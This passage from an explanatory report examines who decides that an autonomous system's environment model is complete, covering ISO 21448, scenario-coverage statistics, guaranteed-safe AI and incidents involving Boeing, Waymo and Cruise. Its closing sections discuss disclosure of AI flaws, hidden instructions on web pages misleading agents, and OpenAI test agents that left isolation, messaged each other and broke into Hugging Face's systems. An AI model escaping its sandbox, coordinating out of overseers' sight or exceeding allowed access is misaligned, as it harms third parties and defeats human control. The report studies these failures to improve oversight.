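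The test has also become less useful for measuring capability. While every model failed on the hardest network, the institute could use it to show that a new model was not yet dangerous in this respect. Now that two models succeed every time, the institute can't use it to determine which of them is more capable or how much a successor has improved. That would require active defenders or a harder network.

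## Who decides that a model of the environment is complete

An assessor can learn that an environment model is incomplete by finding something on the street that it omits. No observation can prove that the model is complete, because an incomplete model fits the observations as well as a complete one until someone observes what it omits. Anyone who wants to release a vehicle therefore needs a rule for when to stop looking for omissions, and someone has to apply that rule.

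There are several rules for deciding whether a model of the environment is complete, but each needs at least one input that does not come from testing, such as a tolerance, a list of categories or a judgment about which doubts are credible. Whoever supplies that input largely decides whether the model counts as complete.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

The car industry's main rule comes from ISO 21448, a standard on the safety of the intended functionality. ISO (2022) defines this as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits of the equipment that cause danger even though nothing is broken. One of its examples is a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. The standard covers the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms but not cybersecurity threats, which another standard covers.

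*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists four areas into which engineers sort driving scenarios: known and not hazardous (area 1), known and hazardous (area 2), unknown and hazardous (area 3), and unknown and not hazardous (area 4). A hazardous scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 when a test uncovers it. A redesign, or a restriction on where people may use the vehicle, can then move the scenario to area 1.

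The first edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) gives an example of how much judgment it takes to decide that a model of the environment is complete. The radar of an emergency braking system can mistake manhole covers and drinks cans for obstacles. The developers in the example deal with every known trigger except a moving can, which they accept because they assume that cans very rarely roll in front of a car.

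Engineers can examine known scenarios one by one. For unknown ones, the standard requires proof by statistical testing that the risk is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (2024). In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the calculation for emergency braking, where the danger is that the car brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it.

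1. Divide the distance that all cars drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, human drivers have one per 3 million kilometres.
2. Apply a safety factor. With a factor of 2, the system may brake without reason at most once in 6 million kilometres.
3. Assume that such events occur independently and at a constant average rate.
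4. Work out the test distance. By the rule of three, the developer needs 18 million kilometres without a single false braking.

Betschinske and colleagues looked for ways to shorten the test driving, but all of them had gaps and none could fully replace road tests. For more highly automated cars, the same calculation gives distances too long to drive in practice. Yet they quote a draft of a related specification, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that cars that drive themselves with a person on call need about as much road testing as today's driver assistance, a figure that evidently does not come from the calculation.

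The process ends in a recommendation. Under the 2019 edition, reviewers ask four questions:

1. Did validation take in all the specified uses and the triggering events that engineers had identified?
2. Can the vehicle reach a safe fallback state when necessary?
3. Was there enough testing, with no dangerous unintended behaviour?
4. If such behaviour did occur, is there evidence that the risk is still not unreasonable?

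If the answers to the first three questions are favourable, the result is "acceptance". If the third answer is unfavourable but the first, second and fourth are favourable, the result is "conditional acceptance", and the developer must show by a set date that the risk is not unreasonable. Any other combination leads to "rejection". The 2022 edition also ends in a release recommendation, and adds a clause on the period after release. Betschinske and colleagues explain that this clause requires developers to monitor the vehicles in use and may require them to check whether their original estimate of residual risk was accurate.

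The first question concerns only triggers that somebody has identified, so the assessment of area 3 depends entirely on the statistical estimate. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard offers 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are. The estimate is also hard to improve if there are very many triggers, each very rare. Suppose 10,000 different triggers each occur once in a billion kilometres. On average, one of them occurs every 100,000 kilometres, and a developer who finds and fixes a hundred of them removes 1% of the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of them may then be economically infeasible, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

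In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) identify a more basic problem with the standard. It defines hazards and triggering conditions in terms of "hazardous behaviour" but never defines that term. Its diagrams explain the term through those same hazards and triggering conditions, which would make the definitions circular. Two careful assessors could therefore count different events and reach different estimates. Putze and colleagues suggest starting from physical harm and building the other definitions on that, which would remove this source of disagreement.

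### Counting kinds of scenario

Another approach is to count kinds of scenario and stop when new ones have become rare, much as the Good–Turing estimate uses the types seen only once. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) extracted more than 200,000 scenarios from recordings of motorway traffic and showed that, under certain conditions, the scenarios can cover 100% of what is in the recordings. They leave to later research the question of whether the recordings cover what happens on the road.

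Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) address part of that question in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They use the coupon collector's problem, a puzzle about how many packets a collector must buy to own every picture in a set. A neural network first sorts three-second scenes from German motorways into a chosen number of categories, and the share of scenes in each category gives its probability. The researchers then add an imaginary, unseen category with a small probability *p*. They simulate drawing scenes at random until every category has come up, including the imaginary one, and repeat this 100,000 times. The required size of the data set is the number of draws that is enough in 95% of the repetitions. They infer with 95% confidence that a data set of that size contains every category more common than *p*.

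| Probability *p* of the unseen category | Scenes needed, 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The network learned its categories from 9,841 scenes. By the standard in the first row, that is more than enough for 64 categories but only a third of what 128 would need. A finer division creates categories that contain very few scenes, and whoever collects the data has to wait for those scenes too. The same recordings can therefore count as complete or incomplete depending on how finely someone chose to divide them, and Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable measure for the right number of categories.

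In the last row, the division hardly matters because the imaginary category is so rare that it determines the answer, which is roughly 3/*p* by the rule of three. If the scenes followed one another without a break, a category with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would come up about once in 83 hours of driving. A data set that is complete in this sense may still lack anything rarer. The scenes also record only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so rain and fallen cargo cannot form their own categories. The researchers balanced the data so that about two-thirds of the scenes lead to a lane change, which is far from the mix in real traffic.

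Developers can produce scenarios faster with a learned simulator, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car under test. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a stopping rule for such tests in *WM-Cov*. Testing may stop when, over a recent series of runs, coverage has hardly grown, few new kinds of failure have appeared and the range of the estimated failure rate is narrow enough. The tester chooses all three tolerances. The share of unusable runs must also stay low. This matters because 690 of 1,219 dangerous-looking events from one simulator were artefacts of the simulation.

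In one set of simulated tests, this rule allowed testing to stop after 66 runs, while a rule based on coverage alone needed 109. But counting new kinds of failure requires deciding which kinds are new. When Cui and colleagues checked 141 labels, exact agreement was only 41%, mainly because of borderline duplicates. They say their evidence does not establish that a system is safe enough.

New failures can also stop appearing because the simulator has begun to repeat itself. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes the related point that a simulator's results are useful only if the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system it tests and covers the relevant operating domain. Nobody can know that it covers the domain unless someone has already judged a model of the environment to be complete.

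### Doubts that could overturn the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (see the first section) examine the argument for safety instead of counting scenarios, and they want that argument to be *indefeasible*, a term from philosophy. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a person can have good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck. Some philosophers responded that knowledge also requires that no further fact would undermine those reasons. In Bloomfield and Rushby's version for engineers, the people responsible must be confident that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change the decision.

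Reviewers go through the safety case claim by claim and look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or might not follow from the evidence. They record and investigate each defeater, and may then refute it, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt whose risk is small enough. For example, a reviewer might object to the claim that drivers who approach the shuttle react within 1.5 seconds, because drivers on the phone take longer. The developer can measure reactions on the route, program a larger gap, or show that such drivers are rare enough to keep the total risk below the ceiling.

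With this method, a doubt counts as soon as somebody has a good reason for it. A single fact can be enough, even if ten thousand tests have passed and nobody knows how often the problem occurs. Reviewers also leave a written record of the doubts they considered, so a later reader can see which ones they missed.

The weak point of Bloomfield and Rushby's test is the word "credible", which any such test needs because reviewers can always imagine far-fetched events such as a meteor strike. For 14 years nobody publicly raised the possibility that a Wi-Fi device might install the same key twice. A conscientious reviewer in 2010 could have checked the proofs and reported that no credible doubt remained. The verdict depends on who takes part, and a developer's own staff will tend to have the same blind spots as the designers. The test works best when some of the reviewers have a reason to want the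 argument to fail.

### An explicit model that others can audit

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI want the developer to write the environment model down as mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines this model with a specification of which effects are acceptable and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model, or bounds the probability that it does. The model must include every future effect that matters to the specification, but it need not describe the world completely. Where it cannot be exact, it should allow for too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

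They rank environment models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

- **Level 0:** there is no explicit model, and the assumptions are hidden in the training data.
- **Level 1:** a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read.
- **Level 2:** a learned generator of cause-and-effect models. People test it by checking whether it gives enough weight to specific models made by humans, such as those in the scientific literature.
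- **Level 3:** cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited.
- **Level 4:** models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** no model is necessary, because the specification holds in every possible world.

One system can combine models of different levels, with a stricter model for its sensors than for the people around it. Nobody can write an accurate and readable model of human behaviour, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of behaviours and proving safety for all of them. The shuttle's model might include a child running in any direction at up to 20 km/h, without estimating how likely each direction is. A wider range makes the shuttle more cautious, as in the RSS rules for driverless cars, so it has to drive more slowly.

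The model can also include the chance that it is wrong. If it fails with probability at most ε in each step, a proof over *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the shuttle's model predicts a tenth of a second at a time, an hour contains 36,000 steps, and ε must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹² to keep the chance of a model error below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Establishing that by observation would take about 30 million hours without an error, as long as testing the shuttle directly against the European ceiling. Most model errors would hurt nobody, so the real requirement is less strict, but someone still has to supply ε because it can't be derived from the proof.

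Critics object that the world may be too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if an AI system could reliably carry out dangerous plans, that would show accurate models are possible. This is not convincing, because such a system needs to predict only the effects of its own plan, while a verifier needs to predict the effects of everything the system might do. Their stronger reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world. With an explicit model, people can at least read those assumptions, as Dietterich wanted in the exchange about provably safe cars, and a monitor can compare them with events.

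### Environment models written by language models

Writing a model by hand for every new situation is slow, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could do much of the writing. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They gave five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, descriptions of nine simple games with known rules. Each language model had to produce a formal model of the players, their possible actions, what they can observe and how likely each outcome is. Each made three attempts per game, which gave 135 environment models.

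All 135 models of the environment passed an automatic checklist of required content. All but one also passed a mechanical audit, which checked that each model ran and was consistent, for example that the probabilities of all outcomes added up to one. The researchers then compared each model's structure with a reference they had written themselves, ignoring differences in names and order and looking three moves ahead. Only 28 matched exactly, and the average agreement was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

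Most errors in the games were additions. In a bidding game with two possible bids, Claude Opus 5 introduced four, although the instructions ruled out invented amounts. Its model of the game grew to 101 states. In more open situations, such as the division of scarce resources, four of the five language models mostly left things out. Omissions are usually worse for a safety argument because a planner cannot protect a person who is missing from its model. An invented bid may only waste computing time, though it can also change which strategies seem to work.

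A model can differ from the reference without being wrong, because two people can reasonably describe the same game in different ways. A model that splits one state into two loses points even if it is equivalent. All five language models disagreed with the reference on some of the same games, which Djaffal and colleagues take as a sign that those games allow several sensible descriptions. They also ran the language models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and stronger language models have appeared since. The figure of 28 therefore probably understates how many of the models were usable. But only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game produced an exact match in all three attempts, so one good result is weak evidence that the next will be good.

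The mechanical audit could not distinguish the 28 from the rest. Software can take over the consistency check, which saves work, but someone who knows the situation still has to decide whether the model includes the right things.

### Five possible deciders

| Decider | Information | Incentives | Power to reopen the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The design, failed tests and fleet data | Earns nothing before release, may pay for accidents later | Can change or withdraw the system at any time |
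| Hired assessor | What the developer provides, and experience with other clients | Depends on the developer for the next contract | Can refuse or withdraw a signature |
| Public authority | What it can demand, and accident reports | Takes the blame for accidents, and for delays | Can restrict or suspend an approval |
| Outside researchers | The product on sale, rarely the design | Gain a reputation by finding faults | Can publish and try to persuade others |
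| Courts | Documents and witnesses, under compulsion | Have no stake in the product | Can act only after someone sues |

A hired assessor may know about a problem and sign anyway. In September 2018 the Brazilian branch of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company that also assesses vehicles, declared that the mining company Vale's dam at Brumadinho was stable. Four months later the dam collapsed and killed 270 people. In an email that investigators later found, a TÜV SÜD engineer had written that the dam would probably fail part of the analysis, and that Vale would then ask whether they were going to sign or not. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. Whatever the courts decide, Vale was choosing and paying the company that judged its assumptions about the dam.

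Public authorities do not have this conflict of interest, but they often use the industry's rule. According to Putze and colleagues, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors competent in ISO 21448, and German law accepts compliance with the standard as a sufficient safety assessment. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot system under that regulation in December 2021. An authority that relies on the standard also relies on its undefined terms and uncertain estimate of area 3.

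Outsiders can find gaps in an environment model that others have missed or hidden. In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University published measurements of two diesel Volkswagens on ordinary roads. Both cars had passed the official laboratory test, yet one emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test used a very simple model of the environment, a fixed driving cycle that the cars' software was written to recognise. The engineers had no power to withdraw approvals, and Volkswagen admitted the deception only in September 2015, more than a year later, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

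Courts can force a company to hand over documents, but usually only after an accident. In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash. The driver was using the car's driver-assistance system and reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through a junction and killed a young woman at the roadside. The case depended partly on an assumption about the environment, that drivers would keep watching the road. *The Washington Post* reported that the plaintiffs' expert recovered crash data from the car that Tesla had said it did not have. The verdict came six years after the crash, and the jury had no power to change the software in other cars.

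### The Boeing 737 MAX

Authorities often delegate the decision to the developer on the grounds that nobody else knows the system well enough. In the United States, an aircraft manufacturer's own employees can check its designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In March 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all of this work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation also had a good record, with only one passenger killed in an accident on a major American airline in the previous ten years.

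The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier versions, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle to the airflow. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, safety depended on the pilots, and Boeing's analysis assumed that they would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds.

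For MCAS, the pilots were part of the environment, and Boeing had evidence that its model of them was wrong. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

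In October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure. In December, its analysts estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

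Boeing knew MCAS better than anyone else, but the fatal assumption was about how surprised pilots behave when several alarms go off at once. Airlines, pilots and psychologists knew at least as much about that as Boeing did. Expertise is a good reason to let developers describe their own system, but not to let them decide how everything outside it will behave. The US Congress made a similar distinction in 2020, when it barred the FAA from delegating its findings on critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about human behaviour.

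But delegation does not explain everything. After the first crash, the FAA had the power to ground the aircraft, and its own staff had produced an alarming estimate. It sent pilots a reminder but still relied on them to react as the original analysis had assumed.

### A new vehicle on the shuttle's streets

Suppose that electric unicycles become popular in the shuttle's district. They reach 45 km/h, and their riders switch between road and pavement. Under the European rules, the shuttle has to avoid cyclists who cross at up to 15 km/h. A cyclist at that speed who comes into view 10 metres from the shuttle's path reaches it in 2.4 seconds. If the shuttle drives at 20 km/h, responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in 1.9 seconds, before the cyclist arrives. A unicycle at 45 km/h covers the same 10 metres in 0.8 seconds, and the shuttle would have to drive at walking pace to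 stop in that time.

Under ISO 21448, the unicycle scenario was in area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) until somebody noticed it, and the only protection against it was a residual-risk estimate from streets without unicycles. Once the developer identifies it, the scenario moves to area 2 (known hazardous scenarios), and the tests no longer cover every identified trigger. Under the 2019 criteria, a reviewer who repeated the release decision could not recommend even conditional acceptance until the developer had tested for unicycles or restricted the shuttle's use.

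A coverage count might never show the change. If the shuttle's software labels the unicycle as a bicycle, no new category appears and coverage stays at 100%. Even if the label is correct, but only one encounter in 10,000 involves a unicycle, the operator needs about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of recording one, and by then the residents will have known about unicycles for months.

Bloomfield and Rushby's test responds fastest to new evidence, because one video of a unicycle at full speed is enough to cast credible doubt on the claim that the shuttle can stop for anyone who crosses its path. The claim then fails until the developer answers that doubt. This works only if the video reaches someone whose job is to reopen the argument.

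With an explicit model, the outcome depends on the range of behaviour it allows. If the proof covers road users who cross at up to 50 km/h, it covers the unicycle, even though nobody had thought of one. If the range ends at 15 km/h, a monitor in the shuttle can detect that something has exceeded it and slow the shuttle, provided the sensors measure the speed correctly. Even then, the shuttle may not slow down in time for the first unicycle.

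The shuttle's operator would probably see the unicycles first, but would lose money by reporting them if the authority then ordered the shuttle to slow down. The hired assessor's contract may have ended with the approval. A resident with a phone has no such financial conflict, but cannot know that 15 km/h matters unless the developer has published the figure. As conditions of approval, the authority could require the developer to publish it and to respond by a set deadline to anyone who shows that a road user has exceeded the limit. Other people could then discover errors in the model, although the developer would still write it.

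## How monitoring and incidents change the threat model

A resident's video of a fast unicycle can correct a threat model only if people detect the event, reproduce it and find its cause. They must then decide whether it is another instance of a known hazard or the first of a new class, and revise the hazards, assumptions or approved conditions to match. A finding can get lost at any step. Waymo's trouble with American school buses illustrates the whole process, because the company had to date its own steps in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

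### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, other drivers must generally stop and wait, because children may be crossing. Waymo had programmed its cars to do this, but had also given them a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this problem before the prediction method changed.

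Waymo's fleet monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then passed it. Waymo recognized only later that this was the first in a series. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so a single event was easy to overlook.

The school district in Austin, Texas, did not know that it had better evidence, recorded by the cameras on its buses that film passing vehicles. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that bus drivers had not reported the incidents to the district, and that staff reviewed the recordings only after a similar case in Atlanta prompted a federal investigation. Austin ISD told Waymo in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that it had counted 19 violations by 20 November.

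Only Waymo could take the next steps, because outsiders could see a car pass a bus but only Waymo had the internal records needed to find out why. In October its engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent, which they could do only because the company had been counting them, and traced them to the new release. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. On 2 December, 71 days after the first known case, a more senior board compared the events with how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles.

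Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. The citations all fell between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, this is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Ordinary test driving would have needed about 3.6 million miles for a 95% chance of producing at least one. Tests aimed at school buses could have found the fault much sooner, but someone would first have had to suspect that a change in prediction might affect driving around school buses.

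### What the repair left open

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. By mid-January 2026 the district's total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

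The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, described one of the later cases in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car with nobody in it stopped correctly for a bus in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

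Whether the January case was a new instance or a new class of failure depends on how the class is defined. If the class is "the software treats a waiting car as an obstacle to the bus", the repair may have fixed it, and the January case is something new. If the class is "the car passes a stopped school bus", the repair removed one cause and left another. Engineers tend to prefer the first definition because it identifies what to fix. For a certificate the second is safer, since a child in the road faces the same danger either way. The January case also exposed the assumption that a human remote assistant gives the right answer. Revising the threat model would mean adding a wrong answer to the list of hazards and then, for example, requiring a second opinion before a car may pass anything that resembles a school bus.

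In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That period includes several months of school, so the lack of citations is a sign of improvement. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and the first known case in 2025 did not lead to one.

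Narrowing the approved conditions is usually the fastest revision because it doesn't require a diagnosis. Waymo's cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, so the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while engineers were still working on a permanent remedy, according to an NHTSA recall notice. It similarly restricted freeway driving after finding that a car might enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed, according to another NHTSA notice.

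Such a restriction protects people only while it lasts. Waymo's cars were back on freeways by November, when three of them drove into the construction closure south of San Francisco. At the end of that month, the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

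### Inputs unlike the training data

A vehicle can directly report some departures from its approved conditions, such as rain or darkness, because it measures them. Recognising something unfamiliar in ordinary weather is much harder. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with a traffic sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operating domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the network may not have learned the sign from the few training images available. The network may also fail to recognise a sign for which it had plenty of images, because of its training settings. All three can cause the same misreading, but the first calls for a stricter boundary, the second for more data and the third for different training. An alarm can also result from a blurred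 camera rather than a change in the street.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs mostly rely on distance or density. A distance detector compares a new input *x* with every training example *xᵢ* and raises an alarm if even the nearest one is too far away:

> min *d*(*x*, *xᵢ*) > τ.

A density detector flags rare kinds of input by fitting a probability distribution *P* to the training data and raising an alarm if −log *P*(*x*) exceeds a threshold. Dietterich points out that the choice of distance matters even for a density detector, because any density depends on which inputs count as close together.

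Distances between raw pixels are of little use because moving the camera slightly changes nearly every value. Engineers therefore measure distances between the network's internal features, the list of numbers into which it converts an image. Neither distance nor density methods can guarantee detection, because the network may convert a new object and a familiar one into the same numbers. Both objects then get the same scores, and no threshold can separate them. This can happen because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, which doesn't reward it for representing things it has never seen.

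Dietterich and Alex Guyer showed the effect in 2022 by training a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then testing it on the other four. The network represented each image as a point in a 384-dimensional space. Training had moved each known class away from the centre of this space in a different direction. Most of the novel images stayed near the centre, and the rest landed among images of known classes. A detector that flags points far from all others would miss many images in both groups. Dietterich and Guyer suggested that such detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If so, a detector might miss a unicycle next to a clearly visible car, because the car supplies the familiar features.

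Density models can fail to identify unfamiliar inputs. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind trained such models on CIFAR-10 photographs and found that they assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they had learned from.

Detection has improved a great deal since then. Dietterich attributes this to advances in deep learning and to the large vision models he recommends, though he still sees no guarantee of detection. The developers of these models add artificial snow and rain to the training images and rotate them. Such a model may never have seen a one-wheeled electric board, but it probably has the features to represent one as different from a bicycle.

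Recent work considers what a system should do with an uncertain alarm. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want perception software to report "unknown" along with its confidence, rather than present its best guess as fact, as many systems would. A monitor can then hand control to a simpler, verified program. They would also record the assumptions about each component in numbered versions, updated as the model, the operating domain and the evidence from use change. Their paper is a research agenda, and they list certification over a system's lifetime among the unsolved problems.

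Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if novelty is rare. In the shuttle's log, about 40 of every 10,000 unusual events are of a new type. A detector that catches 95% of new types and wrongly flags 5% of the others would raise 536 alarms, of which 38 would be correct. Staff who find nothing in thirteen alarms out of fourteen may stop looking carefully and overlook new types that the detector correctly flagged. A higher threshold would leave them fewer alarms to check, but the detector would miss more of the new types.

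### Near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents and reveal some of the same weaknesses before anyone is hurt. Dietterich, drawing on studies of unusually reliable organisations, recommends counting the anomalies and near misses that an operator detects. The simplest kind of near miss is a breach of the safety margin around a known hazard. If the shuttle must keep two metres from pedestrians, its sensors can record every time it comes closer, along with each case of extreme steering or braking.

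Some near misses don't appear in a system's logs, and often only the person who got out of the way knows they happened. In Dietterich's example, a pedestrian sees a car coming and jumps aside. The car stays outside its two-metre limit, so its log shows nothing unusual, but it would have violated the limit if the pedestrian had been looking at a phone. To find such cases, software has to estimate what would have happened if the other person had not reacted, which requires a causal model of how people and vehicles affect one another. Dietterich proposes this as a thesis topic and does not present a working tool.

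Witnesses need a reason to report, especially if they made the mistake themselves. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation authority generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, though, because it rises both when flying becomes riskier and when people trust the system more.

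Dietterich would let a system make some repairs itself once someone has confirmed the cause. For example, a car could add a new danger area to its route planner or prepare examples for retraining. Other problems require people to redesign the system, so Dietterich wants developers to keep the original design process "on standby", including its tools and rejected alternatives, so that engineers can resume it when a new hazard appears.

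### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, detected a serious failure within hours but still lost its permission to operate, because the information did not properly reach the authorities. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too, and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

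The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The designers had treated pulling over after a side impact as a way to reduce risk, because it clears the road, but they had assumed that nobody was under the car. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a human driver, so random driving would probably not have revealed the problem.

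Cruise met its regulators the day after the collision. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned of the dragging only later, from another agency. The department received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video at the first meeting. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise asked to review its conduct, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the full video but had internet trouble, and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time of the meeting.

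On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars because it considered the cars unsafe and because the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A regulator can revise its view of a hazard only using the information it has. If the department had seen only the first part of the video, it would have recorded a different class of event, in which a robotaxi braked for a pedestrian whom another driver had thrown in front of it.

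### Reporting flaws in general-purpose AI

Software security has a standard procedure for reports from outsiders, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the manufacturer privately, gives it an agreed period to prepare a repair, often 90 days, and then publishes. If many manufacturers have the same flaw, a neutral coordinator informs them all. Vanhoef followed this procedure for the Wi-Fi attack in 2017. In July he wrote to the makers of the products he had tested, in late August a coordination centre in the United States alerted the rest of the industry, and in October he published.

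*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a similar procedure for general-purpose AI. Researchers would file standard reports that state the system and version, how to reproduce the flaw and whom it could harm. Developers would set up disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and would promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose models may have the same flaw. Flaws often transfer between models, as the cyclic attack did between Go programs, so a researcher who now tells only one company may leave others exposed.

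Language models complicate the procedure because their answers vary. If a prompt gets a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts, a developer who tries it twenty times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may close the report. The developer would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. The report therefore needs to include how often the flaw appeared and under what settings. The developer may also be unable to fix the whole class of flaws before publication, since variants of old attacks have often worked on retrained systems. In that case, ninety days of secrecy help only if the developer can at least make the attack harder or limit the damage.

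Harm that has already occurred needs a different kind of report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, which differ in, for example, who reports to whom, whether near misses count, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses methods from accident investigation to trace the chain of causes behind incidents involving software agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The chain may start with the developer's training and design choices, continue with external conditions such as a hidden instruction on a web page, and end with the agent's reasoning error. A report that covers only the agent's error encourages a fix for that single instance.

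### OpenAI's agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the missed signals in detail. The developers had intended many of the agents to work in isolation, without internet access. On 12 May one of them left a message for others on an internal software service, and on 26 May one reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May.

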